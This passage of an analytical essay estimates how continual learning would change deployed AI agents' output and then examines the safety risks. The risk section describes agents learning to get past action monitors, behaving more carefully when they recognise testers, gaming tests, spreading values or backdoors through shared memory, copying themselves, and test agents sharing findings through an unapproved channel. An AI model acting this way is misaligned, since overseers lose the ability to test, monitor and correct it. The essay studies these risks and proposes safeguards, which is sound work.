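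The closest evidence is an OpenAI study of individual accounts, in which people sent more messages a day and used ChatGPT for more purposes the longer they had it. This suggests that habits change gradually over a long period. The study probably overstates how much a typical person changes, because people who found ChatGPT useless will have stopped using it and dropped out of the later figures.

This last delay could be shorter or longer for agents than it was for chat. A company whose agent handles refunds can keep it on that task and still benefit as it learns, without anyone needing a new idea. But most of the larger gain that Patel predicted requires companies to give agents whole jobs that people now do, which would mean reorganising work.

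### How learning would spread differently

Reasoning helps with the user's current question, and the user can compare the answer with a faster one and decide whether it was worth the wait. An agent that has just gained the ability to learn gives the same answers as before, so customers would have to leave the feature on for weeks to tell whether it helped.

Companies decide which features to keep by testing them, and a short test would undervalue learning. OpenAI, for example, sets the default thinking time through ongoing experiments that weigh answer quality against speed. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, a fleet that had no usable records and spent 10% of its chips on learning would be behind for nearly all of a two-week test and less than 2% ahead at the end, but far ahead after a year. A provider relying on that test might well drop the feature.

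Unlike reasoning, learning needs access to a customer's records. For example, OpenAI gave the default model it released in May 2026 to all ChatGPT users and developers, Axios reported, but at first offered the model's improved personalisation only to Plus and Pro subscribers on the web.

ChatGPT's memory also spread slowly. OpenAI began testing it with a small group in February 2024 and opened it to Plus users in late April, except in Europe and Korea. Free users got the version that draws on recent conversations in June 2025. Outside Europe, it turned on automatically for anyone who already had memory enabled, but people in the European Economic Area and Switzerland had to turn it on themselves. The large upgrade of June 2026 went first to Plus and Pro users in the United States, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other plans and countries over the following weeks.

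Employers are another obstacle. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced Computer History, a feature that records what someone does in selected apps and websites so that they don't have to explain their work again. A learning agent would need very similar data. The feature is off by default, and in a company an administrator has to allow it before any employee can opt in. OpenAI's dots are also off by default for large companies. But OpenAI gave those companies a two-week preview of its Work agent, then turned it on automatically unless an administrator had refused. A provider that introduced learning the same way would reach many more firms.

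People who have already agreed to share their records seem fairly relaxed about how those records are used. OpenAI says more than 70% of people who use ChatGPT's health feature let it draw on their connected data without asking each time. These people chose to connect their health data, so the share among all users would be much lower.

In some ways, continual learning could spread more easily than reasoning did. An agent can keep notes or train in the background, so customers would not have to wait longer for each answer, which was one of the main complaints about reasoning, or decide whether to use it for each question. Providers would also find learning harder to withdraw. Free users lost no accumulated work when they lost automatic reasoning, but a customer whose agent had spent six months learning the business would lose all that learning and would probably complain much more loudly.

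### A range for the rollout share

The precedent of reasoning models supports only a wide range of estimates. The figures below are for the share of a fleet's work done by agents that learn from their own customer's work.

| Time since release | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| One month | 3% | 15% | 40% |
| One year | 10% | 40% | 80% |

The low figure for the first day assumes that the provider starts with a small test group, as OpenAI did with memory. The high figure assumes a release like the memory upgrade of June 2026, to paying individuals in one country. Such a release would cover 20% of the fleet's work if paying customers accounted for 60% of that work, a third of their share came from the United States, and the release reached everyone eligible on the first day.

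The middle figure for the first day is for an ability that customers can use but that is off by default. Weighted with the same 60%, Altman's numbers from before GPT-5 come to a little under 5%, and his numbers from three days after the launch come to about 17%, still inside the range. These weights are guesses, and they treat shares of users as shares of work. That is more reasonable for learning than for reasoning, because learning can apply to everything an agent does once someone switches it on.

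There is no published figure for the use of reasoning exactly a month after the default changed, so the middle row depends most on judgement. It assumes that the provider extends the ability to more plans and countries within weeks, as OpenAI did with its memory upgrades, and that many companies leave it off until their legal and security staff review it.

Use after a year depends most on whether the provider turns learning on by default. If customers have to find the option themselves, they could use it as little as ChatGPT users used reasoning before August 2025. The low figure is slightly higher than that because developers and companies, who use agents most, adopted reasoning faster than people who chat. The high figure assumes that the provider turns learning on for everyone and keeps it on. Even then, some customers will refuse access to their records, and some people will not use the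 feature, like the 14% who had never tried reasoning.

Updates would reach customers much faster if a provider only retrained the shared weights more often on pooled experience, because customers would have nothing to switch on. ChatGPT users would get each version within days, and OpenAI generally removes an old model from ChatGPT 90 days after its successor arrives. The rollout share among those users could therefore approach 100% within three months. Companies whose software calls a particular model by name would move more slowly.

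## A worked estimate of the jump

The rollout share is the last number needed to estimate how much a fleet's output would change when its provider switches on continual learning. Nobody has measured any of these numbers in a deployed fleet, so the estimate depends on guesses. A reader with a better guess for one of them can substitute it and see how much the estimate changes.

### The procedure

The estimated size of a gain can depend heavily on what is measured. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers judged AI models' answers to thousands of tasks from their own occupations. The length of task that the models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, but the same answers showed their failure rate on course to halve only every 2.2 to 2.8 years. The models did almost as well on long tasks as on short ones, so a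 small rise in success at every length greatly increased the length of task they could complete at a given success rate.

The estimates below use the amount of useful work a fleet completes per day on a fixed number of chips, compared with the day before the release. Fixing the number of chips leaves out growth that the provider simply buys. The other inputs are these:

| Input | Meaning | Values used | Status |
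|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Rollout share | 0.2 to 1 | 0.2 inferred from the spread of earlier ChatGPT features, 1 assumed |
| *L* | Months of stored records | 12 | Assumed |
| *f* | Fraction of those records that agents can learn from | 0 to 0.5 | Assumed |
| *b* | How strongly experience raises output | 0.3 | Assumed |
| *c* | Share of chips moved from serving customers to learning | 0.05 or 0.1 | Inferred from the compute that weekly updates might take |

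The exponent of 0.3 is an assumption because the experimental results differ so much. Agents repeating the same tasks improved faster than it implies, while agents whose work kept changing hardly improved.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Multiply *f* by *L* to get *E*, the usable experience on the first day.
2. Compute *g* = (1 + *E*)^*b*, the output of a learning agent compared with its output before the release.
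3. Compute the output of the whole fleet as (1 − *c*) × (1 + *a* × (*g* − 1)).
4. For a later date, add each month's rollout share to *E* and repeat steps 2 and 3 with the rollout share on that date.

### Three cases

Suppose a fleet completes 1,000 jobs a day. In a very favourable release, the provider turns learning on for everyone at once, agents can learn from half of a year's records, and learning takes 10% of the chips. The remaining chips could complete 900 jobs a day at the old rate. Six months of usable experience makes each agent 7^0.3, or 1.79, times as productive, so the fleet completes about 1,610 jobs on the first day.

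In a cautious release, learning agents do a fifth of the work, they can use a tenth of the records, and learning takes 5% of the chips. The remaining chips could do 950 jobs, down from 1,000. Without learning, the learning agents would have done 190 of these. They now do 241, and the other agents still do 760, for a total of 1,001. Customers who use the feature have agents that do 27% more jobs on the same chips, but the provider's total output has hardly changed.

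If the same cautious release comes with no usable records, the fleet completes 950 jobs on the first day, down 5% from 1,000. If the rollout share then climbs steadily towards 0.5 over the year, the fleet gets back to 1,000 jobs a day after a little more than three months and reaches about 1,250 by the end of the year.

| Release | First day | After three months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
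| Favourable | 1.61 | 1.80 | 2.18 |
| Cautious | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.30 |
| Cautious, no usable records | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

Both cautious rows assume the same rise in the rollout share. After a year they are only about 4% apart, so a customer would struggle to tell which provider had started with records.

The favourable release is hard to achieve, partly because two of its assumptions are hard to satisfy together. A rollout share near 1 in the first days is plausible only for an update to the shared weights, but the richest records belong to individual customers, and a shared update can use little of their content. Learning from those records is more likely to begin as a feature that each customer has to opt in to.

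New agent products also tend to start small. According to Rooprai's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*, Anthropic opened Duet, an assistant that watches a user's connected apps, as a preview with a waiting list for paying individual subscribers in the United States. Duet counts toward those subscribers' existing usage limits. If a learning agent did the same, its users would notice that learning left them less usage for everything else.

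The favourable case also assumes that the fleet was the same size all year. If it had grown fourfold during the year, half of its records would hold 3.2 months of work at its present size instead of six, and the first-day gain would drop from 1.61 to 1.39.

### The jump in months of progress

A jump can be expressed as the time the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. If output was doubling *d* times a year, a jump to *J* times the old level equals 12 × log₂(*J*) / *d* months of growth. Assuming one doubling a year, the jump from the favourable release equals about eight months of growth. The cautious release with no usable records starts about a month behind where the fleet would have been without learning, and is about four months ahead a year later.

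The faster output was already growing, the less time it would have taken to match the jump. The favourable release would equal four months of growth if output on a fixed number of chips had been growing fourfold a year, and more than two and a half years of growth if it had been growing by 20% a year.

If output doubles every year, a five-year jump, about the size of the one AI Impacts found in computer chess, requires 32 times the output, and a ten-year jump requires 1,024 times. Even if learning is on for everyone, all of a year's records are usable, the exponent is 0.5 and learning takes only 5% of the chips, the fleet would reach 3.4 times its old output, equivalent to 21 months of progress. On these assumptions, a jump as large as the one in chess would have to come from something the formula leaves out.

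### Which guess matters most

The next table changes one input at a time. The third column starts from the favourable release on its first day, and the fourth from the cautious release without records after a year. The rollout share in the fourth column is its level at the end of that year, having started at 0.2.

| Input | Range | Favourable release, first day | Cautious release without records, after a year |
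|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout share *a* | 0.2 to 1 | 1.04 to 1.61 | 1.03 to 1.79 |
| Usable fraction *f* | 0 to 1 | 0.90 to 1.94 | 1.25 to 1.59 |
| Exponent *b* | 0.1 to 0.5 | 1.09 to 2.38 | 1.04 to 1.56 |
| Share of chips *c* | 0.2 to 0.05 | 1.43 to 1.70 | 1.06 to 1.25 |

If everyone has learning on and agents have plenty of records, the exponent matters most on the first day. After a year, the rollout share matters most because it sets both how much of the work improves and how quickly experience builds up. The usable fraction makes a large difference at first and a much smaller one later.

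These rankings depend on the starting point, because the inputs multiply each other. With the cautious release, raising the exponent to 0.5 lifts first-day output only to 1.04, since four fifths of the work doesn't use learning. Making every record usable gives 1.17, and turning learning on for everyone gives 1.20. No single change gives a jump of more than about 20%, so anyone forecasting a large one has to defend several favourable guesses at once.

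The share of chips used for learning is never the largest factor in the table, but it can cancel out a small gain. On the first day, the fleet's output rises only if *a* × (*g* − 1) is greater than *c* / (1 − *c*). With a tenth of the chips used for learning (*c* = 0.1) and a rollout share of 0.2 (*a* = 0.2), agents would need to be 56% more productive, which takes 3.4 months of usable experience.

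The formula also keeps *c* fixed while *a* rises, which suits a shared update because it takes the same compute to train however many customers use it. Personal notes or add-on weights take more compute as more customers use them. If learning took 5% of the chips at a rollout share of 0.2 and 12.5% at 0.5, the fleet without usable records would reach 1.15 times its old output after a year instead of 1.25.

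### When a small improvement lets an agent take over a job

The formula treats an agent that does 5% more work as 5% more valuable. This could be badly wrong if customers treat an agent that can nearly do a job quite differently from one that can do it.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as steps in a fixed order. A person can do each step by hand or have the AI try it, checking each attempt until one succeeds. The AI can also do several steps in a row while the person checks only the last one. Longer runs need less checking but fail more often, because the AI has to get every step right.

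In one example, a person needs six minutes for a hard step and eight for an easy one, and checking the AI's attempt at the easy one takes four minutes (the units are added here). An AI of quality α gets the easy step right with probability α and the hard one with probability α^11. When α is 0.80, the fastest plan for the person is to use AI only for the easy step, which takes 11 minutes of the person's time in total. Raising α to 0.92 cuts this to 10.3 minutes. Just above that level, it becomes faster to let the AI do both steps and check once, and at 0.98 the person spends 5.1 minutes. The second improvement in α is half the size of the first but saves more than five minutes, compared with less than one minute for the first.

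At the switching point, both plans take the same amount of the person's time, so that time doesn't drop suddenly even though the AI's share of the steps goes from half to all. Past that point, each further improvement saves more time than it did before. This kind of threshold produces a jump in output only if the improvement arrives all at once, as it would if agents learned from old records on release day. If agents gain experience gradually, the time saved grows faster after the switch but doesn't jump.

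Demirer and colleagues found some support for their model in data on how people use AI. The steps done by AI come in unbroken runs far more often than chance would produce. This supports the idea that neighbouring steps go to AI together, but it does not test how suddenly firms switch. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) reach a similar result in *O-Ring Automation*, using a model in which the qualities of all the tasks in a job are multiplied together. In their model, firms automate in discrete jumps, sometimes covering several tasks at once, even when the technology improves smoothly.

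A threshold for unsupervised use could greatly change the result of the cautious release. Suppose a job has 20 steps, the agent gets each one wrong 2% of the time, and customers will leave it unsupervised only if it succeeds in at least 80% of attempts. It succeeds in 67%, so a person has to supervise it, and the agent saves only two hours on a ten-hour job. If learning halves the error rate to 1% a step, the agent succeeds in 82% of attempts, and the customer needs only two hours for spot checks and repairs. The agent then saves eight hours, four times as many, with about the same amount of computing.

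If we measure output by the time people save, and every customer using the feature was just below the bar, the cautious release gives 0.95 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 4), or 1.52 times the old output, instead of 1.00. If only a tenth of them were just below it and the rest gain the formula's 27%, the result is 1.05. All the numbers in this example are assumed, and the result depends most on how many jobs are just below the bar.

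Evidence for a sudden jump is mixed. Mertens and colleagues collected more than 60,000 judgements and found little sign of models suddenly mastering groups of tasks. Success rates were about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long, and the best models' success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% to over 70% between the spring of 2024 and the summer of 2025. That pattern suggests a steady gain as models become able to do more tasks. But each model got all the information it needed in the prompt and had to answer in 700 words or fewer, so the study is weak evidence about agents that have to find things out for themselves over several days.

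Mertens and colleagues also compared their results with METR's tests on software and research tasks, where success falls about four times as steeply with task length. One explanation they offer is that those tasks have more definite right answers. If so, sharp thresholds are more likely in programming than in most office work, and the clearest reports of a threshold do come from programmers. Willison (2026) thought GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 were only incrementally better than earlier models but had crossed "an invisible capability line" in November 2025, after which many harder coding problems became possible. Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different* describes a similar jump with Opus 4.5. Both accounts are impressions from heavy users.

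The Remote Labor Index tests something closer to a whole job. Agents get real freelance projects, such as redesigning a ring or animating an advertisement, and succeed only if people judge the result at least as good as a professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year, and Fable 5 scored about twice as high as Opus 4.8. Part of the rise came from better software around the models, and Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others. It still failed on five projects out of six. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) also argues that such projects are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do whole jobs.

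The bar also depends on how reliable a customer needs the agent to be. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the tasks models could complete 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they could complete 50% of the time. The test had too few tasks to measure higher success rates such as 95%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed extrapolating by assuming that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. Under that assumption, a customer who wanted 99% success could hand over tasks only one sixty-ninth as long as those the agent completes half the time.

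Ord has since changed his mind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his newer view that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, and argues that success rates on a mixture of tasks cannot settle the question. In contrast, *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covered 23,392 test runs, found that one model succeeded on 22% of long tasks when a constant failure rate predicted 33%. Assuming a constant failure rate could therefore make an agent seem either further from the success rate a customer requires than it is, or closer.

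A commenter on Patel's December 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site argued that automating all of an AI researcher's work would be massively more valuable than automating 90 to 99% of it, so continual learning has to reach a certain quality before it makes a great difference. Arithmetic supports this. If people still do 10% of the work, research can go at most ten times as fast, however quick the agents are. If people do 1%, the limit is a hundred times.

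But automating the last part of a job can be expensive. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) models the cost of making AI more accurate and finds that, for most tasks, the last gains in accuracy cost disproportionately more, so firms often do best to automate only part of the work. An agent that learns on the job might make those gains cheaper. If it doesn't, many customers would stop below the threshold even after an update made it possible to cross.

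A threshold can also arise from how firms affect one another. In the model in *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), the most profitable choice for one firm depends on how many others have automated. A small improvement in AI that works unattended can start firms switching, and they then keep switching even if the models stop improving. The final effect could be large, but it would take time because firms switch only when they next revise their plans. If each firm did so once a year on average, half of those still relying on people would have switched after about eight months.

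### Better learning methods and limits outside the agent

The formula keeps *b* fixed, but agents that do AI research might find better ways for agents to learn. In his reply to Patel's June 2025 essay, Greenblatt expected AI systems to automate AI research fully before they could learn on the job from as few examples as the best people can. If so, they would be working on the learning method while it could still improve a lot. Suppose the fleet that began without usable records gets an exponent of 0.4 after a year and can process all its stored experience again. Its output would rise 11% in one release, from 1.25 to 1.39 times the original level. This would be its first sudden gain, because its output fell on release day. For the fleet with the favourable start, output would rise 34%, from 2.18 to 2.92 times the original level, compared with 61% on release day. If the new method helped the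 agents find the next one, the gains could compound, and no fixed exponent would describe them.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a slower kind of compounding. In its model, using machines for a task produces data that makes them better at it. If every kind of work needs the others and more data always helps, the machines take over one task after another until they do everything. They would take over each task on crossing a threshold, but would build up the experience to reach it gradually.

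Outside limits would make the gain smaller. If agents' work takes up half of a project's time and they do it 1.6 times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.2 times as fast. The other half may be spent waiting for a signature, a delivery or a building inspector. Mertens and colleagues also point out that collecting the information an AI needs for a task can be difficult, costly or restricted by regulation, and that small firms in particular may not be able to afford the set-up. A learning agent could reduce some of this work, for example by finding out where a firm keeps its price lists, but it cannot shorten the waiting.

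### Observations that would replace the guesses

Providers could measure most of these numbers, and customers could measure some of them without the provider's help.

- **Output and its earlier trend.** Count the jobs that the same customers accept without corrections, per unit of computing, for a year before the release and a year after. Use people to judge difficult work. On the Remote Labor Index, an automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, and people accepted 6.25%.
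- **Rollout share.** Publish the share of agents' tasks, not of users, done with learning on after a day, a month and a year.
- **Usable records.** Let one group of agents study the old records and start another group blank, without letting the groups share lessons. If the blank group needs six weeks to reach the level the other had on its first day, the records are worth about a month and a half of experience. This gives *f* × *L* directly.
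- **Exponent.** See how much more the blank group does after a month in which all of its work used learning. An increase of 7% implies an exponent of 0.1, 23% implies 0.3 and 41% implies 0.5. Repeat the test after a year, because the exponent may fall as lessons start to overlap.
- **Cost of learning.** Record the share of chip time that goes to learning. Outsiders can get a rough idea from changes in speed, price and usage limits on release day.
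- **Thresholds.** Run an agent on the same job many times, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* recommends, and see at which step it fails. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) advises companies to measure reliability at each step on their own tasks instead of relying on benchmarks. Then ask customers what success rate they would need before leaving the agent unsupervised, and count the jobs that fall just short of it.

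## What a sudden gain across deployed agents would mean for AI risk

Some people worry little about AI escaping human control because today's agents are limited, citing, among other limits, that agents learn almost nothing from their work. If a software update can remove that limit, that reason for reassurance will disappear when the update ships. How soon the agents would then become dangerous depends on how fast they learn and whether anyone notices what they are learning.

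### Why agents that cannot learn seem safe

Taking control from people who resisted would probably be a long project. An agent would have to learn how its opponents work, notice which plans had failed and try better ones, perhaps for months. An agent that forgets every session would repeat the mistake that got it caught. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, a LessWrong post, predicts that developers will give agents memory, because even data entry goes better for someone who remembers the common errors. It is uncertain only about how soon they will do it and how much it will help.

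*These are my reasons to worry less about loss of control* also argues that an agent built on a language model might improve the software around it, but that improving the model itself takes a new training run, with weeks or months of computing. The author therefore expects that people will approve each improvement and that progress will stay fairly slow until someone invents a different approach. Continual learning that updates the weights could be such an approach, because the model would train whenever it was in use and nobody would have to decide to start a run.

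Other sceptics concluded there was plenty of time. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) listed continual learning and memory among the weaknesses of current models. It cited a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. It also saw no evidence that agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. That assessment is out of date, since Anthropic now says Claude leads about a quarter of the work on its next models.

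Astral Codex Ten's blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that a missing ingredient doesn't mean the danger is far off. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last breakthrough of a given size came *T* years ago, the chance that the next one comes within *t* years is *t* / (*T* + *t*). The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which dates from about 2010, it gives the same chance within about five years. These estimates are crude because they use no information about AI except two dates. The post's point about computing is more solid. Developers needed five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, mostly because they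 had to build larger and larger models. They now have the computers, so they could try a new method at full size almost immediately.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes the worry that models would become much more capable just as developers switched to a way of learning whose effects on alignment (whether an AI's goals and behaviour match what people want) they poorly understand. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic, also accepts that such a change is possible. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he defends his view of AI as a technology like earlier ones "unless and until there is some future discontinuity".

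### If agents improve slowly

With the illustrative numbers used earlier, even a very favourable release raised a fleet's output by only about 60% on the first day, and a cautious one hardly changed it. An agent that learns nothing new during the day is no more dangerous at the end of it. The protection that sceptics rely on would therefore wear away over months.

The drawback of a slow gain is that tests before release cannot detect it. If agents improved by studying old records, the provider could let them study first and then test the result. But if they improve by working, the provider tests them before they have learned anything from that work.

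Average output is also a poor measure of danger. An agent that discovers how to get past the program that checks its actions may do no more work than before, but it has become much riskier. The reply to the sceptics is therefore too strong as a claim about the first day. After that, nobody could still assume that agents were harmless because they could not learn.

### Tests that go out of date

A provider's tests of an ordinary model stay valid until the next version, because the weights do not change in between. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an invented coding assistant, CodeBot, to show how learning during use would change this.

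CodeBot refuses to write malicious software in its tests, and the developer releases it. It then learns from the suggestions users accept and the corrections they make. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for good reasons, which also makes it better at attacking software. Other users push back when it refuses a request, and because most of them have legitimate purposes, it gradually refuses less. It might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask and behave more carefully when it sees them. After six months, the test report no longer describes how CodeBot behaves, even though nobody has attacked it.

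Catastrophic forgetting could also erase a model's safety training, which is stored in the same weights as its other skills. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative applies this warning only to changes in weights. If an agent retrieves a harmful document, the provider can delete the document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, take a wider view that includes memory files and long conversations. They point out that long conversations already weaken current models' safeguards, and they imagine a medical assistant that learns from sympathetic conversations and becomes worse at reasoning about patients' privacy. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, an agent with frozen weights lost most of its newly learned habit of asking for missing information, which supports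 the wider view.

Ideally, a provider would test an agent again after every update. If a million customers each had an agent that updated daily, the provider would have to test a million different agents every day. An agent may also learn from the tests and get better at passing them without becoming safer. A provider could avoid this by testing a copy and then discarding it, but that would not reduce the number of tests.

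Testers could instead give an agent an artificial memory before release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* doubts that this would be realistic enough, because months of real work produce chains of events that are hard to invent. For example, a customer complains in March, the agent changes its method in April, and by June it draws a general conclusion about complaints. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose running agents through many possible histories before release to see how they change, then using monitors after release to predict how each one will develop. They acknowledge that prediction may face the same obstacles as in other changing systems, such as the weather, where small initial differences can grow large.

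Continual learning would weaken other safeguards too. Developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, but a deployed learner could pick it up from users. A malicious user could supply it one piece at a time, which is harder to catch than a single upload of training data. Developers adjust monitoring programs to the released version, so the programs may raise false alarms about an agent that has changed or miss new kinds of failure. Chan's *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* similarly notes that many alignment methods assume a single, fixed base model.

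Researchers may eventually be able to check the inside of a model with less effort than its behaviour. For example, if they identified 50 internal features that make a model refuse harmful requests, a provider could check after each update that those features still worked. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares this to checking that a car's brakes are still connected. But current methods mostly describe a model that stays fixed.

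### How one agent's lesson reaches the others

During training, a developer can remove exercises that reward bad behaviour, but a deployed learner trains on whatever its customers' work rewards. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this to people who become less honest about how they spend their time when their employers reward billable hours. It also cites a 2026 experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it.

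If each agent learns alone, a bad lesson stays with one customer. Suppose each agent has a one in a million chance each month of learning something harmful, the same as for a rare lesson in the bookkeeping example. Among a million separate agents, about one will learn it each month. If the million agents pool everything they learn, there is a 63% chance that the whole fleet will have the lesson after one month and a 95% chance after three. A filter that caught nine in ten harmful lessons would cut the one-month chance from 63% to about 10%.

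Pooling what the agents learn by averaging their weight changes would probably lose such a rare lesson, but a shared library of notes can pass it on intact. An attacker could get around the averaging by using many accounts. Patel asks how developers would stop users from planting backdoors, hidden triggers for bad behaviour, in the shared model. A provider that discovered a backdoor could return to an earlier version, but it would lose the useful lessons learned since.

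Some values may spread more easily than others. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* reports Alex Mallen's argument that an agent that wants long-term influence has a motive to pass its values to later copies, unlike one that merely prefers short emails. Chatbots have already spread personalities by persuading users to post text that recreates the same personality in other people's chats. With shared memory, agents could do this without human help. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test shared findings through an unapproved channel, so instances can pool information even without a learning feature.

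### Reasons for reassurance

Patel expects plenty of notice because early versions of continual learning will probably be incomplete. Companies already sell some early versions. Trajectory, the start-up that retrains customers' models on the customers' own work, keeps people in control of the learning process, and its founders told Inc. Russia that this makes it much safer than unsupervised self-improvement. Researchers can try out new kinds of test on such products and on agents that keep notes.

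People and monitoring programs can also read notes. If an agent writes down a dangerous conclusion, a provider can find it and delete it before other agents see it. A detailed memory could help an honest agent explain what it did, and a provider could use the same learning system to correct mistakes quickly. If notes are enough for most jobs, as *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues, providers would have less reason to sell agents that change in ways nobody can read. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* says it is somewhat unlikely that companies would release such agents to the public. Companies might instead use these agents internally and release fixed snapshots as often as they could test them.

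This arrangement could break down. Anyone can modify an open model, and if open agents whose weights change freely became much more capable, commercial developers might follow. Hard research, such as work on cancer, may also need weight changes. If companies kept the agents used for that research to themselves, the danger would be greatest inside those companies. Text notes are also a risk, because an agent could copy them and start another copy of itself elsewhere without stealing any weights.

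Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on LessWrong, suggests that early continual learning may alert the public before it brings the main danger. He thinks training on text gives models broad but shallow ability, while reinforcement learning gives them deeper, more inventive ability, but only in skills that developers choose by hand. An early learning feature might adapt agents to their jobs at the shallow level. The agents would become much more useful to companies, people would lose jobs, and politicians would pay attention, but the agents would still lack the general inventiveness that Nesov associates with human extinction or loss of power. His suggestion would be wrong if agents could use reinforcement learning to teach themselves new skills.

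Nesov's readers raised two main objections. One thought that continual learning would greatly lengthen the tasks agents could do, which would itself be dangerous. Another doubted that the public distinguishes one advance from another, and described a professor who in February 2024 offered students extra credit for telling ChatGPT that he was the leading expert in his field, because he believed that they were teaching it. Someone who thinks chatbots already learn from every conversation may not notice when they start to. Job losses would be harder to miss, but they could lead to laws about employment rather than safety.

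### Inspections and rules

In August 2026, Patel argued that governments should not lock in safety rules for AI now, partly because most proposals assume that a developer finishes training a model before deploying it. If the model changes every day, he argued, testing it at release will make little sense. He thinks nobody knows what the technology will look like even in a year, so a law could force companies to keep using an outdated approach. If governments do check models, he would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections.

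Anthropic already checks itself in a similar way. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes an August edition covering an unreleased model. Later checks can correct earlier ones. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a later report raised the company's rating of the risk in February from very low to low, because the first assessment had overlooked the platforms on which contractors give feedback. An outside inspector might have found the gap sooner, but might also have missed it.

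Inspections at fixed intervals could miss large changes. With the illustrative exponent of 0.3, agents make 20% of their first year's gain in the first month and 45% in the first three. If Cursor repeated its five-hour training cycle continuously, it could release more than 400 versions between quarterly inspections. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring a new test whenever a model has changed too much from the version that evaluators tested. That would catch a sudden change between inspections, but there is no mature way to measure how much a model has changed. Patel's warning about locking in rules too early also applies to this proposal.

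Some requirements would be useful whatever form learning takes. A provider could record what its agents learn, keep a tested version to return to, and apply a lesson only after a monitor has approved the work it came from. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that this last step would reduce capability only slightly. Patel's predictions give a reason to introduce such requirements before continual learning ships. He expects companies to feel pressure to release their best models earlier, and customers to find it hard to leave an agent that knows their business. Once customers rely on such an agent, a government that ordered the provider to withdraw it because of a fault would also take months of accumulated knowledge away from them. Record-keeping also needs to start early because, after an accident, investigators may be unable to reconstruct what an agent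 had learned if the provider did not log it.
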